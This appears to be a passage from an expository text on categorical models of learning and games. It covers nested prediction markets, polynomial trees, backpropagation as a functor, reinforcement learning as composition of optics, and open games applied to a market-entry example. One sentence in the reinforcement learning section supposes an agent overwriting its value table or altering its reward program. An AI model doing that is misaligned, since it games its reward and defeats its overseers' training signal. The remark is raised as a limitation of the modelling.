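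We could instead put all three in a single market, where Ann and Bob start with 1/4 each and Cat with 1/2. The price is again 0.45.

| Trader | Forecast | New weight, nested markets | New weight, single market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | 0.25 × 0.8/0.45 = 4/9 |
| Bob | 0.4 | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 | 0.25 × 0.4/0.45 = 2/9 |
| Cat | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.5 × 0.3/0.45 = 1/3 |

Shapiro and Spivak prove that the two always agree. Let μᵢ be the weight of inner market i, Pᵢ its price for the actual outcome, and νᵢⱼ the weight of trader j inside it. Updating both levels and multiplying gives

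(μᵢ·Pᵢ/P) × (νᵢⱼ·γᵢⱼ/Pᵢ) = μᵢ·νᵢⱼ·γᵢⱼ/P

The inner price cancels, which leaves the update for a single market. Someone who sees only the forecasts and outcomes can't tell whether a trader is a person or a firm with its own internal market.

Other sensible rules fail this test. A more cautious market might multiply each weight by the square root of the trader's probability and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. In the example, Cat's new weight is 41.4% if the markets are nested and 41.8% if they are not. Such a market still works, but a theorem about one market would no longer cover a market of markets.

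The proof also assumes that all levels learn the outcome at the same moment. Shapiro and Spivak leave organisations whose parts run at different speeds to future work. Their other main example is gradient descent, in which feedback flowing through a network changes its weights.

### Interfaces that change

Each box in Org has a fixed polynomial. The inputs it accepts can depend on its current output, as they do for the thermostat with a fuse, but the set of outputs and the inputs that go with each one never change. *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* (Spivak, February 2026) removes this restriction by replacing polynomials with polynomial trees.

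Each node of a polynomial tree carries a polynomial, the interface at that moment. The node has one branch, leading to another node, for each pair of an output and an input that the interface allows. This is the same construction as the behaviour trees in the thermostat section, applied to a machine whose outputs are themselves polynomials. We can encode a finite polynomial as a list of its exponents, so that y² + 1 becomes (2, 0). The machine's possible inputs are the output-input pairs that its current polynomial allows.

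One of Spivak's examples is a login protocol, seen from the client's side. The client can first send "login", to which the server replies "success" or "failure", or "quit", which gets no reply. The interface is y² + 1. After a failure it stays the same. After a success it becomes

String·y^String + String·y^Int + 1

where String is the set of texts and Int is the set of whole numbers. The three terms are a query that returns a text, a write command that returns a status number, and a logout. The tree is infinite, but it is easy to describe because it has only two different nodes. It resembles the session types that programmers use to check the order of messages.

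A map between polynomial trees is a tree of maps, with a wiring for each stage the exchange can reach. For example, a read-only client has the same login stage as the full protocol, but afterwards can only send queries and log out. The map from its tree to the full protocol's tree takes each message to itself, before and after login.

Spivak's second example is a stem cell that outputs some concentration of a growth factor and has three receptors, each of which detects a concentration. If L is the set of concentrations, the cell's interface is Ly^{L³}. A strong signal on the first receptor turns the cell into a neuron with a single receptor, whose interface is Ly^L from then on. A strong signal on the second lets it grow without changing its interface. A strong signal on the third kills it, and its interface becomes 0, the polynomial with no positions.

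Giving the dead cell the interface 0 causes trouble, because a running machine has to show some output at every step and 0 has none. The fatal signal could arrive at any step, so by Spivak's condition for a machine to fit a tree, no machine can have this stem cell's interface. As with the blown fuse, the repair is to use y instead of 0 as the dead cell's interface, so that the cell's machine and its neighbours keep running.

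Three stem cells can also form an organ whose own interface stays fixed at Ly^L. At first the wiring must distribute the organ's input over nine receptors. If one cell becomes a neuron, there are only seven receptors, and the tree of maps must include a wiring for the new set.

Spivak builds a bicategory called OrgTr, whose objects are polynomial trees and whose arrows are wirings with states, as in Org. In Org, a changing wiring from p to q is a map from p to q at every step, whereas in OrgTr it can be a map between different polynomials at different steps. His example is an image generator whose output resolution increases during training. The example is speculative, and he has not implemented it. OrgTr contains Org as the case where the polynomial and the wiring rule are the same at every node of a tree.

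Org and OrgTr differ partly in bookkeeping. In Org, we could list all the login protocol's messages in one large polynomial and write a client that sends them in the right order. But that interface would also allow a query as the first message, so every wiring would need a rule for a case that should never arise. In OrgTr, the order is part of the interface, so wirings don't need that rule.

### What still has to be listed in advance

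One objection to all the earlier models is that they fix an agent's sensors, actions and partners in advance, whereas a real agent's can change. Polynomial trees partly answer this because they can model a cell losing receptors, a client gaining commands, and the wiring around them adapting.

But a tree has to specify the next interface for every possible exchange. If the stem cell distinguishes only low and high concentrations, it has two outputs and eight combinations of signals, so the first node has 16 branches. Spivak describes what a strong signal on each receptor does, but a complete tree must also specify what happens when the first and third are both high. A short rule can often cover all the cases, as in the login protocol. The tree doesn't predict which branch the agent will follow.

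Any deterministic model fixes what would happen in every case it covers, so this alone is not a defect. The problem is that some influences appear on no branch of the tree. The login tree leaves out an attacker who steals a session and sends queries without logging in, and the cell's tree leaves out a virus that enters without touching a receptor. A modeller who learns of the attack can draw a new tree that includes it, but the old tree contains no step that leads to the new one. The modeller also still decides where the cell or the server ends, which is a separate problem for an agent whose boundary nobody has drawn.

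The changes that the tree includes depend only on the history of outputs and inputs. A sensor can burn out when its input is too strong, or wear out after a thousand steps, since depth in the tree is the number of steps taken. If a sensor can fail at random, the model needs an input that reports the failure.

The choice of partners is even more restricted. The company chooses between two suppliers that are already in the diagram, and Ann and Bob's market has only two weights. To let a third trader join later, we could include her from the start as a box with interface y and change her interface when she arrives. The update rule would then need a way to choose her first weight, which the rule for two traders doesn't provide. Spivak leaves examples of organisations that change in this way to future work.

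## A network trained by gradients and an agent trained by rewards

Ann and Bob's market changes the weight it gives each trader after every outcome. A neural network also has weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and training changes them after each example or batch. Large networks have billions of weights in many layers. Training is compositional if we can update each layer using only signals from its neighbours and still get the same result as updating the whole network at once.

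### Parametrised maps and lenses

A parametrised map from X to Y consists of a set P of parameters and a function f: P × X → Y. If g: Q × Y → Z is another one, their composite has parameters P × Q and is the function

(p, q, x) ↦ g(q, f(p, x))

The Para construction turns a category with side-by-side composition into a new one whose arrows each take parameters as an extra input. A network is an arrow in this new category whose parameters are its weights, and stacking layers is composition.

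A parametrised lens also has a return path at every port. It goes from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) with parameters (P, P′), and its two functions are:

forward: P × X → Y

backward: P × X × Y′ → P′ × X′

The backward function takes feedback about the output and produces feedback about the parameters and the input. In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) place a controller, such as a training algorithm or a player in a game, at the parameter port. They add that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. In the function w·x, for example, w and x play the same role, and the modeller chooses to treat w as the weight and x as the input.

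### Two layers by hand

In this example, a network has two layers, each multiplying its input by one weight. The weights are 2 and 3, the input is 1, and the correct output is 5. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1.

The backward function of a layer comes from the derivatives of w·x. If v is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then

(w, x, v) ↦ (x·v, w·v)

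where the first entry is the derivative with respect to the weight and the second is the derivative with respect to the input. One training step goes as follows:

1. The first layer turns 1 into 2, and the second turns 2 into 6. The loss is ½(6 − 5)² = 0.5, and its derivative with respect to the output is 6 − 5 = 1.
2. The second layer returns (2·1, 3·1) = (2, 3). Its weight becomes 3 − 0.1·2 = 2.8, and it passes the 3 back.
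3. The first layer returns (1·3, 2·3) = (3, 6). Its weight becomes 2 − 0.1·3 = 1.7.

The new output is 1.7 × 2.8 = 4.76, and the loss falls to 0.0288.

We can also treat the loss as one function of both weights, ½(w₁w₂ − 5)². Its derivatives are w₂(w₁w₂ − 5) = 3 and w₁(w₁w₂ − 5) = 2, so the new weights are again 1.7 and 2.8. The two methods agree because the second layer uses its old weight to compute the 3 it passes back. If it updated its weight first, it would pass back 2.8, and the first weight would become 1.72.

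Training does not use the 6 that comes out at the input, but deep dreaming uses it to change the input while keeping the weights fixed. With a step size of 0.02, the input becomes 1 − 0.02·6 = 0.88 and the output becomes 5.28.

### Backpropagation as a functor

Computing derivatives layer by layer from the output backwards is called backpropagation. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, proved that it respects composition, using a slightly different kind of message. Their learners pass back a target value instead of a derivative. A learner from A to B consists of:

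- a set P of parameters;
- an implementation I: P × A → B;
- an update U: P × A × B → P, which takes an input and a target output and returns new parameters;
- a request r: P × A × B → A, which returns a target for whatever produced the input.

Only a chain of learners needs the request. The training data give an input for the first layer and a target for the last, so the first layer's target has to come from the request.

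For a layer that multiplies by w, with the loss above and step size ε, the last two functions are

U(w, x, y) = w − εx(wx − y)

r(w, x, y) = x − w(wx − y)

The second layer receives the input 2 and the target 5, so its new weight is 2.8 and its request is 2 − 3·1 = −1. The first layer then trains on the input 1 and the target −1. Its new weight is 2 − 0.1·1·(2 − (−1)) = 1.7, as before.

Fong and colleagues interpret the request as a corrected input that would have reduced the error. In this example, the request of −1 would have made the error much larger, because the second layer would have output −3, which is 8 away from the target. The update is still correct because the first layer uses only the difference between its output and the request. That difference is 3, the derivative that the lens passed back.

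The theorem starts from a fixed step size ε and an error function e(x, y) for an output x and a target y. It has two conditions on e:

- e is differentiable;
- for every output x₀, the function that sends y to the derivative of e with respect to x at (x₀, y) is invertible.

Under these conditions, gradient descent is a functor from differentiable parametrised maps to learners, and it preserves both end-to-end and side-by-side composition. It sends a map to the learner that updates its parameter p to p − ε∇ₚE, where E is the total error. So composing the maps and then applying gradient descent gives the same learner as applying gradient descent to each map and then composing the learners. The maps can be any differentiable parametrised functions, not only layers of a network.

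The second condition is needed because the request has to encode a derivative as a target. The Huber loss fails this condition because its derivative lies between −1 and 1: the loss equals half the squared error for errors of size up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that. In our network the first layer needs a target at which the derivative is 3, and no such target exists. The theorem does not cover cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, because its derivative is undefined at outputs of exactly 0 and 1. In practice the outputs stay strictly between these values, and Fong and colleagues show that the requests exist in that case.

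Two learners also count as the same if they differ only by a relabelling of the parameters, which avoids the grouping problem that arose in decorated cospans and in Myers' early systems theory.

### Losses and optimisers as lenses

*Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024) passes back the derivatives themselves, as in the first calculation, so it doesn't need the invertibility condition. The account first appeared in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021). It treats every part of a training step as a parametrised lens. The loss takes the network's output as its input and the correct answer as its parameter. The learning rate is a lens that closes off the far end by supplying the number the loss needs to start the backward pass. If that number is 0.1, every derivative comes out already multiplied by 0.1.

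The theory represents differentiation by an operation R that turns each map f: A → B into a backward map A × B → A. R must satisfy seven axioms, including the chain rule, but composing training steps uses only the first five. This generality lets the theory cover Boolean circuits, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose a circuit computes w·x with w = 0 and x = 1, and the correct answer is 1. The loss is the sum of the output and the answer, which is 1 whenever they differ. Passing this 1 backward gives a weight change of x·1 = 1, and adding it to w makes w = 1, which corrects the output.

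An optimiser is the rule that turns derivatives into new weights. Cruttwell and colleagues describe it as a lens attached to the parameter port. Its forward map produces weights from the optimiser's stored state, and its backward map updates that state. In this table, g is the step size times the derivative with respect to a weight w, and v is a stored velocity.

| Optimiser | What it stores | Weight the network uses | New store |
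|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | w | w | w − g |
| Momentum | w, v | w | v′ = 0.9v + g and w − v′ |
| Nesterov momentum | w, v | w − 0.9v | v′ = 0.9v + g and w − v′ |

Momentum adds part of each step to the next one. If the velocities start at 0, its first step is the same as gradient descent's. On the second step, gradient descent takes the output from 4.76 to 5.02, while momentum overshoots to 3.98. The lenses compose in both cases.

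If two layers share a weight, a copy map sends it to both in the forward pass and adds their derivatives in the backward pass. Training on several examples at once works the same way, with one copy of the network for each example.

### An update that needs the whole network

The optimisers in the table treat each weight separately, so giving each layer its own optimiser is the same as giving the whole network one. The widely used Adam, which stores running averages for each weight, has this property too. Some common operations lack it, such as clipping the gradient by its global norm, which engineers often do to prevent very large updates. They compute the length of the vector of all derivatives, and if it exceeds a limit, they scale every derivative down by the same factor.

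In our network the derivatives are 3 and 2, so the gradient's length is √13 ≈ 3.61. Clipping it to a length of 1 gives 0.83 and 0.55. Clipping each layer separately would give 1 and 1, which changes the direction of the step as well as its size.

A more complicated rule for each layer wouldn't help either. Suppose the second weight is 1 and the target is −1. The output is then 2 and the error is 3, so the first layer receives 1·3 = 3, as before, and its weight and input are also unchanged. But the second layer's derivative is now 2·3 = 6, so the gradient's length is √45 ≈ 6.71 and the first layer's clipped derivative should be 0.45 instead of 0.83. No function of the first layer's weight, its input and the derivative it receives can give both answers.

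The backward pass could also carry a running sum of squared gradient entries. The total would then be available at the first layer, but the second layer also needs it, and the backward pass has already gone through that layer. A second pass through the network would solve this. Clipping is still a lens on the combined parameter port. Its forward map is the identity, and its backward map does the scaling. But this lens acts on all the layers together, and we can't build it from a separate lens for each layer.

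### A correct update can be a bad one

The functor theorem holds for every step size. With a step size of 1, the weights in our example become 2 − 3 = −1 and 3 − 2 = 1, the output is −1, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 18. Updating layer by layer still gives the same result as updating the whole network. Fong and colleagues do not require learners to converge, and they note that an update does not always improve the output in practice.

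A network that fits its training examples may still be wrong on new inputs. Suppose training continues until the network turns 1 into exactly 5, so that it outputs 10 on the input 2. The updates are the same whether the examples come from the rule 5x or x + 4, since both rules turn 1 into 5. But the correct output for 2 is 10 under the first rule and 6 under the second.

The theorems do not improve training either, because they describe the same updates that ordinary backpropagation computes. Cruttwell and colleagues wrote a Python library that computes gradients by composing lenses. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, a model built with it is about as accurate as an equivalent one in Keras, a mainstream deep-learning library. This is evidence that the implementation is correct. The mathematics does add a precise account of which parts of a training program we can replace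 separately.

### One diagram, two kinds of motion

A loss can play the same role in training as potential energy does in mechanics. Spivak made this exact in his June 2026 paper with a kind of diagram called a smooth adaptive arrangement. It consists of:

- a space Q of parameters, with a rule that turns derivatives into motion (in training, this includes the learning rate);
- a lens that carries outputs forward and inputs back, and may depend on the parameters;
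- a potential U, which gives a number for each combination of parameters, inner outputs and outside inputs.

To run the diagram, we also choose what the system stores, and Spivak gives a functor to machines with polynomial interfaces for each of two choices. Under the first, the machine stores only its position in Q. For a neural network, this gives gradient descent, with backpropagation as the backward part of the lens. Under the second, the machine stores position and momentum, which gives motion in the style of Hamiltonian mechanics.

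A particle has position q, potential ½q², and a rule that multiplies derivatives by ½. If it stores only its position, each step takes q to q − ½q. If it also stores a momentum p, one simple version of the rule first takes p to p − q and then adds half the new p to q. The particle starts at position 1 with no momentum.

| Step | Position only | Position and momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
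| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 4 | 0.063 | −1.063 |
| 5 | 0.031 | −0.719 |

The first particle settles at the lowest point of the potential, and the second swings back and forth past it. Spivak makes the same comparison for a chain of particles joined by springs. Storing only positions gives a discrete version of the heat equation, in which differences between neighbours fade. Storing momentum as well gives the wave equation. He also proves that when the springs are ideal and nothing acts from outside, each step of the system with momentum preserves a quantity that for one particle is area in the plane of position and momentum, so the system can't settle to rest from every starting point. The same potential can therefore describe a system that settles or one that never does, so knowing what a system minimises doesn't tell us whether it will reach the minimum.

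The form of U also restricts what a system's goals can be about. The potential inside a box can depend on the box's inputs but not on its outputs, which can affect only potentials outside the box. For example, a thermostat could have a potential that is lowest when its input is "ok", but not one that depends directly on the signal it outputs. The modeller has to supply U, as with the loss of a network.

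### Value iteration as composition

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of correct answers. Suppose there are two states, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. Moving from the first state to the second earns a reward of 1, and staying in the second earns 2. The other two actions earn nothing. The discount is 0.5, meaning that each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

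A policy chooses an action in each state. Under the policy that moves from the first state and stays in the second, the value of a state is the total discounted reward from there on. Value iteration, in its simplest form, starts with any estimate V and repeatedly replaces it with

V′(s) = reward(s) + 0.5·V(next(s))

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, describe this step as composition. Let S be the set of states and ℝ the real numbers. The policy and its rewards form a lens from (S, ℝ) to (S, ℝ):

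forward: s ↦ next(s)

backward: (s, v) ↦ reward(s) + 0.5·v

A value function V is a lens from (S, ℝ) to (1, 1), since its backward map takes a state and returns a number. Putting the first lens before V gives a lens whose backward map is V′.

| Round | Value of the first state | Value of the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
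| Limit | 3 | 4 |

The limit satisfies 4 = 2 + 0.5·4 and 3 = 1 + 0.5·4. From round 1 on, each round halves the remaining error, because the backward map multiplies v by 0.5. In general, the argument needs a discount below 1. With a discount of 1, the same two lenses still compose, but the second state's value grows without limit, through 2, 4 and 6. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto suggest building convergence into the theory by requiring the feedback to take values in spaces with a notion of distance, which they leave to future work.

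Lenses are not quite enough when next states are random, because the formula for composing them uses f(a) twice, once going forward and once going back, and two random draws could land in different states. An optic avoids this by running the forward map once and storing what the backward map will need. It consists of a set M of memories, a forward map from X to M × Y, and a backward map from M × Y′ to X′. For ordinary functions, optics and lenses are the same thing. In the random case, the forward maps are probabilistic and the backward maps use averages. For example, if a move from the first state always earns its reward but fails one time in five, leaving the agent where it is, the value of that state solves V = 1 + 0.5·(0.8·4 + 0.2·V), which gives about 2.89.

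The agent must also improve its policy. In the first state, it compares staying, worth 0 + 0.5·V(first), with moving, worth 1 + 0.5·V(second). This comparison needs the values of two next states, but composing with an optic follows only one path forward and brings one number back. Rodríguez Sakamoto (2025) proves in *Categorical Models in Control Theory & Reinforcement Learning* that no optic gives the policy-improvement step, although textbooks treat policy evaluation and policy improvement as operators of the same kind.

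### Learning from samples

So far the agent has known the rewards and next states in advance. Q-learning drops this assumption. The agent keeps a table Q whose entry for each state and action estimates the value of taking that action in that state and acting well afterwards. It can then choose the best action just by comparing the entries for its current state. Rodríguez Sakamoto gets such tables instead of value functions by composing the same two optics, one for the policy and one for the world, in the opposite order.

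After taking action a in state s, the agent receives a reward r and the next state s′. Q-learning computes a target

r + 0.5·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

and moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards it. Composing with an optic would replace the whole table at once, whereas a sample should change only one entry. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto therefore let the sample enter as a parameter and have the optic return only the entry to change and its target. A separate step writes the result into the table.

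This works directly for SARSA, where the sample also includes the agent's next action a′. The forward map produces the pair (s′, a′), the table returns Q(s′, a′), and the backward map computes the target. Q-learning must read the table more than once to find the largest entry for s′, so its target comes from an ordinary function that isn't made from a lens in this way.

In either case, the function that computes targets becomes the backward map of a larger lens, the model. The model's forward map turns the table into a policy, which an agent then uses in its environment, and the environment's replies come back as samples. Several families of methods have this shape:

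| Method | What comes back from the environment | Does the target use the model's own estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | Nothing, since the model knows the rewards and next states | Yes |
| Monte Carlo | The rewards of a whole episode | No |
| SARSA and Q-learning | One step | Yes |
| Actor–critic | One step | Yes, from a separate value function |

Here are four Q-learning updates for the two-state problem. Every entry starts at 0, each update moves an entry halfway to its target, and we return the agent to the first state before the last update.

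| Sample | Target | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| First state, move, reward 1 | 1 + 0.5·0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Second state, stay, reward 2 | 2 + 0.5·0 = 2 | 1 |
| Second state, stay, reward 2 | 2 + 0.5·1 = 2.5 | 1.75 |
| First state, move, reward 1 | 1 + 0.5·1.75 = 1.875 | 1.19 |

With enough samples of every action, these entries approach 3 and 4. But an agent that always takes the action with the highest entry, and stays when there is a tie, never leaves the first state, because staying earns 0, the target is 0, and the table never changes. Both agents have the same diagram of lenses. The classical convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep exploring every action in every state.

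When there are too many states for a table, a network can estimate the values instead. The parametrised lens of the network then carries the error in its estimate back to the weights. The target also depends on the weights, but the usual algorithm treats it as a constant, so the update is not gradient descent on a fixed loss. A textbook example shows how badly this can go. Suppose a model with one weight w estimates the values of two states as w and 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. With a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each sample of a move from the first state to the second changes w to

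w + 0.1·(0.9·2w − w) = 1.08w

If the model trains only on this move, its estimates grow by 8% with each sample. After 30 samples they are ten times as far from the truth as they were at the start, even though every backward pass computes its derivative correctly.

In all of these diagrams, the table or network lies outside the environment, so the agent's actions can change it only through the rewards and states that come back as samples. But if the agent's actions can affect the computer it runs on, the agent could also overwrite the table or alter the program that computes the reward. We could add the computer to the environment's states, but then the table would be part of both the model and the environment, which the diagram can't represent.

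## A market-entry game built from open games

The learners in the last section faced environments with no plans of their own. In a game, each player's reward also depends on what the other players choose. A standard small example in economics has two firms. An entrant decides whether to enter a market, and if it does, the incumbent decides whether to accommodate it or fight it with a price war. In the version below, each pair gives the entrant's payoff and then the incumbent's:

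- The entrant stays out: (0, 2)
- The entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates: (1, 1)
- The entrant enters and the incumbent fights: (−1, −1)

Game theorists usually analyse such a game as a single object. In *Compositional Game Theory* (2016), Ghani, Hedges and colleagues build it from parts called open games. They call the existence of a theory that does this "somewhat surprising", because moves that are best in the parts of a game need not be best in the whole.

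### The definition

An open game from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of:

- a set Σ of strategy profiles, each containing a strategy for every player;
- a play function P: Σ × X → Y, which turns an observation into a move;
- a coplay function C: Σ × X × R → S, which turns the payoff of that move into a payoff for whoever moved earlier;
- a best-response relation on Σ for each context.

For a fixed strategy profile, play and coplay form a lens. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) explains the backward half, coplay, as counterfactual reasoning, in which a player considers what would follow from each move before making one, so nothing is sent back in time.

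A context is a pair (x, k), where the history x is what the players observe and the continuation k: Y → R gives the payoff for each possible move. The single function k summarises all the other players, however many there are. The profile σ′ is a best response to σ if each player's strategy in σ′ is best for that player when the others follow σ. A Nash equilibrium is a profile that is a best response to itself, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

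The simplest open game with a real choice is a decision, in which one player observes x in X and picks an element of Y to maximise a numerical payoff. A strategy is a function σ from X to Y. In the context (x, k), where k gives the payoff for each element of Y, a strategy σ′ is a best response if σ′(x) maximises k. This condition depends only on the value of σ′ at the observed x.

Suppose the game G comes before the game H. A profile of the composite is a pair (σ, τ), and play and coplay compose as lenses. In the context (x, k), the pair (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) if

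- σ′ is a best response to σ in G, in the context (x, k′);
- τ′ is a best response to τ in H, in the context (P_G(σ, x), k).

Here k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))), so the continuation for the players in G includes what the players in H will do. The history for the players in H includes what the players in G did.

### Two decisions in sequence

The entrant observes nothing and chooses from M = {in, out}. The incumbent observes this move m and responds according to a strategy τ. The incumbent's play function sends m to the pair (m, τ(m)), and its coplay function takes the two final payoffs and returns the first to the entrant. The payoffs listed above are the continuation of the composite. The incumbent can also respond to "out", provided that response has no effect, so only τ(in) matters.

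The entrant's continuation k′ is 0 for staying out. Its value for entering is −1 if τ(in) is "fight" and 1 if τ(in) is "accommodate". The table lists the best responses for all four profiles.

| Profile | Payoffs | Entrant's best move | Incumbent's best response to entry | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (in, accommodate) | (1, 1) | in | accommodate | yes |
| (in, fight) | (−1, −1) | out | accommodate | no |
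| (out, accommodate) | (0, 2) | in | either | no |
| (out, fight) | (0, 2) | out | either | yes |

In the equilibrium (out, fight), the entrant stays out because it expects a price war. But if it entered, the incumbent would get 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so its threat to fight is non-credible. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring best responses after every possible history, including those that never happen.

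The threat survives because the composition rule gives the incumbent's game the history "out" and never evaluates the incumbent's strategy at "in". After "out", the incumbent gets 2 whatever its strategy, so "fight" is a best response. Ghani and colleagues show that for sequential games of this kind, the composite has exactly the best responses of the textbook game, whose Nash equilibria also include the threat.

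Nash equilibrium depends only on the table of profiles and payoffs. The table doesn't show whether "fight" is a commitment or a threat, because it would be the same if the incumbent had to sign a binding contract to fight or accommodate before seeing the entrant's move. Under such a contract, "fight" would not be a bluff, because the incumbent could not reconsider.

### Removing the threat

In his 2016 thesis, Hedges tried to get subgame perfection by changing the rule for sequential composition, but the new rule was incompatible with side-by-side composition, which ruled out the usual diagrams. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (2017) instead introduces an operator that changes the equilibrium condition of a single game. Applied to the incumbent's game, it requires a best response after "in" as well as after "out". Fighting then fails because it gives the incumbent −1, while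 accommodating gives 1, so only (in, accommodate) remains. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) uses the same operator in another entry game, where a second firm can reverse the first firm's decision.

Hedges (2017), in *Morphisms of open games*, leaves the game as it is and changes how we look for solutions. He defines maps between open games, and a map from the trivial game, called a state, picks out an equilibrium. We can compose states of the parts to get a state of the whole. For our game, the calculation goes backwards from the end:

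1. After entry, the incumbent's only equilibrium is to accommodate, which gives the entrant 1.
2. Staying out gives the entrant 0.
3. The entrant's only equilibrium is therefore to enter, and the composite state is (in, accommodate).

The threat is still a state of the whole game, but again it can't be obtained by composing states of the parts.

In Hedges' own, slightly larger example, if the entrant enters, both firms choose between fighting and accommodating without seeing each other's choice. One of the three equilibria is a composite of states, in which the entrant enters and both firms accommodate. In the other two, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. Hedges avoids the dummy response after "out" by using an operator called external choice, where the history determines which of two games is played. In this form, the incumbent's profit of 2 when the entrant stays out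 appears nowhere in the game, because no decision depends on it.

### Separating the players from the arena

The original definition has no explicit players, so it equates the Prisoner's Dilemma with a one-player game. In Ghani and colleagues' version of the dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 2 each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always better for each player, so (defect, defect) is the only best response to every profile. In the one-player game, the player chooses a number from 1 to 4 and receives that many points. This game also has four profiles, and choosing 4 is the only best response to every profile. The theory treats games that differ only by a relabelling of strategies as equal, so it treats these two as the same game.

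In the paper that placed a controller at the parameter port of a lens, Capucci and colleagues fix this by splitting an open game into an arena and its players. The arena is a parametrised lens, with strategies entering through the parameter port and rewards leaving through it. The players are a selection relation on this port. If Ω is the set of strategies and each strategy ω has a reward k(ω), the relation contains the pair (ω, k) when the player finds ω acceptable given k. A player who maximises rewards accepts the strategies with the largest k(ω).

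The Nash product combines two players' relations. It accepts the pair (x, y) if the first player accepts x with y held fixed and the second accepts y with x held fixed. In the entry game, supplying the payoffs closes the arena and leaves a function from the four profiles to their payoffs. The Nash product of two maximisers then accepts (in, accommodate) and (out, fight), so this reformulation does not rule out the threat to fight either.

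One player can now act in several places. Suppose a single owner buys both firms and maximises the sum of their profits. The total is 2 if the entrant stays out or enters and is accommodated, and −2 if it enters and the incumbent fights. The owner therefore accepts every profile except (in, fight). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same change shifts the accepted profile from (defect, defect) to (cooperate, cooperate), which has a total of 4. In both cases the arena stays the same and only the selection relation changes.

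Capucci and colleagues use "cybernetic" for any two-way system with a part that steers it. Another of their examples is a pair of neural networks with opposing objectives, one that generates images and one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The second network appears twice in the diagram with the same weights, once for generated images and once for real ones. Similarly, the joint owner of the two firms acts in two places.

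### Translating game trees

Economists often draw a game as a tree, with a player's name at each branching point. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, turn every finite tree of this kind into an arena with players. Each branching point becomes a decision, followed by an external choice among the games that come after it. Two operations on the parameter port then do the rest:

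- Regrouping assigns all of a player's decisions to that player.
- Cloning copies a single move to several branching points, for a player who can't tell which of them the game has reached.

They prove that the result has exactly the Nash equilibria of the tree. One of their examples shows why regrouping matters. In a game where three players move in turn, all going left is an equilibrium, with payoffs 1, 3 and 1. If the same person makes the first and third moves, it is no longer an equilibrium, because that person can do better by changing both moves at once, which testing each decision separately would miss.

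The drawback is that preferences do not compose as well as arenas do. Games with players can still be composed end to end and side by side, but regrouping and the choice operators have no standard extension to them. For example, the preferences of two separate firms don't determine what their joint owner wants, and adding the profits is only one possibility. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues therefore recommend building the whole arena first and attaching preferences last. The original definition of open games was also more general, since every arena with selection relations gives an open game but not every open game arises this way.

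### Feedback inside the game

In *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, Capucci (2023) criticises this version, which he helped to develop, for having no agents. The arena describes the moves and payoffs, but the players' comparison of alternatives happens outside the diagram, when an analyst applies the selection relation to the finished arena. The word "diegetic" comes from the study of narrative, where it describes things that exist within the story.

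In his version, the feedback is a whole payoff function instead of a single payoff. If f: X → Y is a play function and u gives the payoff of each y, then u(f(x)) gives the payoff of each x, so the forward pass determines the backward one. Another map, the Nashator, takes two players' joint payoff function and current strategies, and gives each player the payoffs of their own alternatives with the other's strategy fixed.

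Suppose the firms are at (out, fight). The entrant learns that entering would give −1 and staying out gives 0. The incumbent learns that both its responses give 2. Each player is now a lens whose forward part shows the current strategy and whose backward part turns the payoff function into a set of best strategies. Together they form a machine with several possible next states:

| Current profile | Possible next profiles |
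|---|---|
| (in, accommodate) | (in, accommodate) |
| (in, fight) | (out, accommodate) |
| (out, accommodate) | (in, accommodate) or (in, fight) |
| (out, fight) | (out, accommodate) or (out, fight) |

Capucci proves that a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is one of its own possible next profiles. In the table, the machine can never leave the equilibrium (in, accommodate), but it can leave (out, fight), since the incumbent is indifferent there and may switch to accommodating, after which the entrant enters. The machine can also alternate between (out, accommodate) and (in, fight) forever, because both firms revise their plans at once, like the writer and reviewer.

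Capucci's comparison with gradient learning matches the two systems part by part.

| | Game | Gradient learner |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent controls | Strategy | Weights |
| Feedback | Payoff function | Derivative of the loss |
| Backward pass | Composing payoffs with play | Chain rule |
| How the agent responds | Selects a set of strategies | Selects a direction of change |

The analogy fails when feedback goes to several agents. In the two-layer network, the derivative with respect to both weights was the pair (3, 2), so giving each layer its own number lost no information. But splitting a payoff function among players does. At (defect, defect) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player learns only what happens if they alone switch, so neither learns the payoff for (cooperate, cooperate), which both would prefer. Capucci notes that there is always a standard way to break up a coalition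 but no standard way to form one, because its members must agree on how to share the payoffs.

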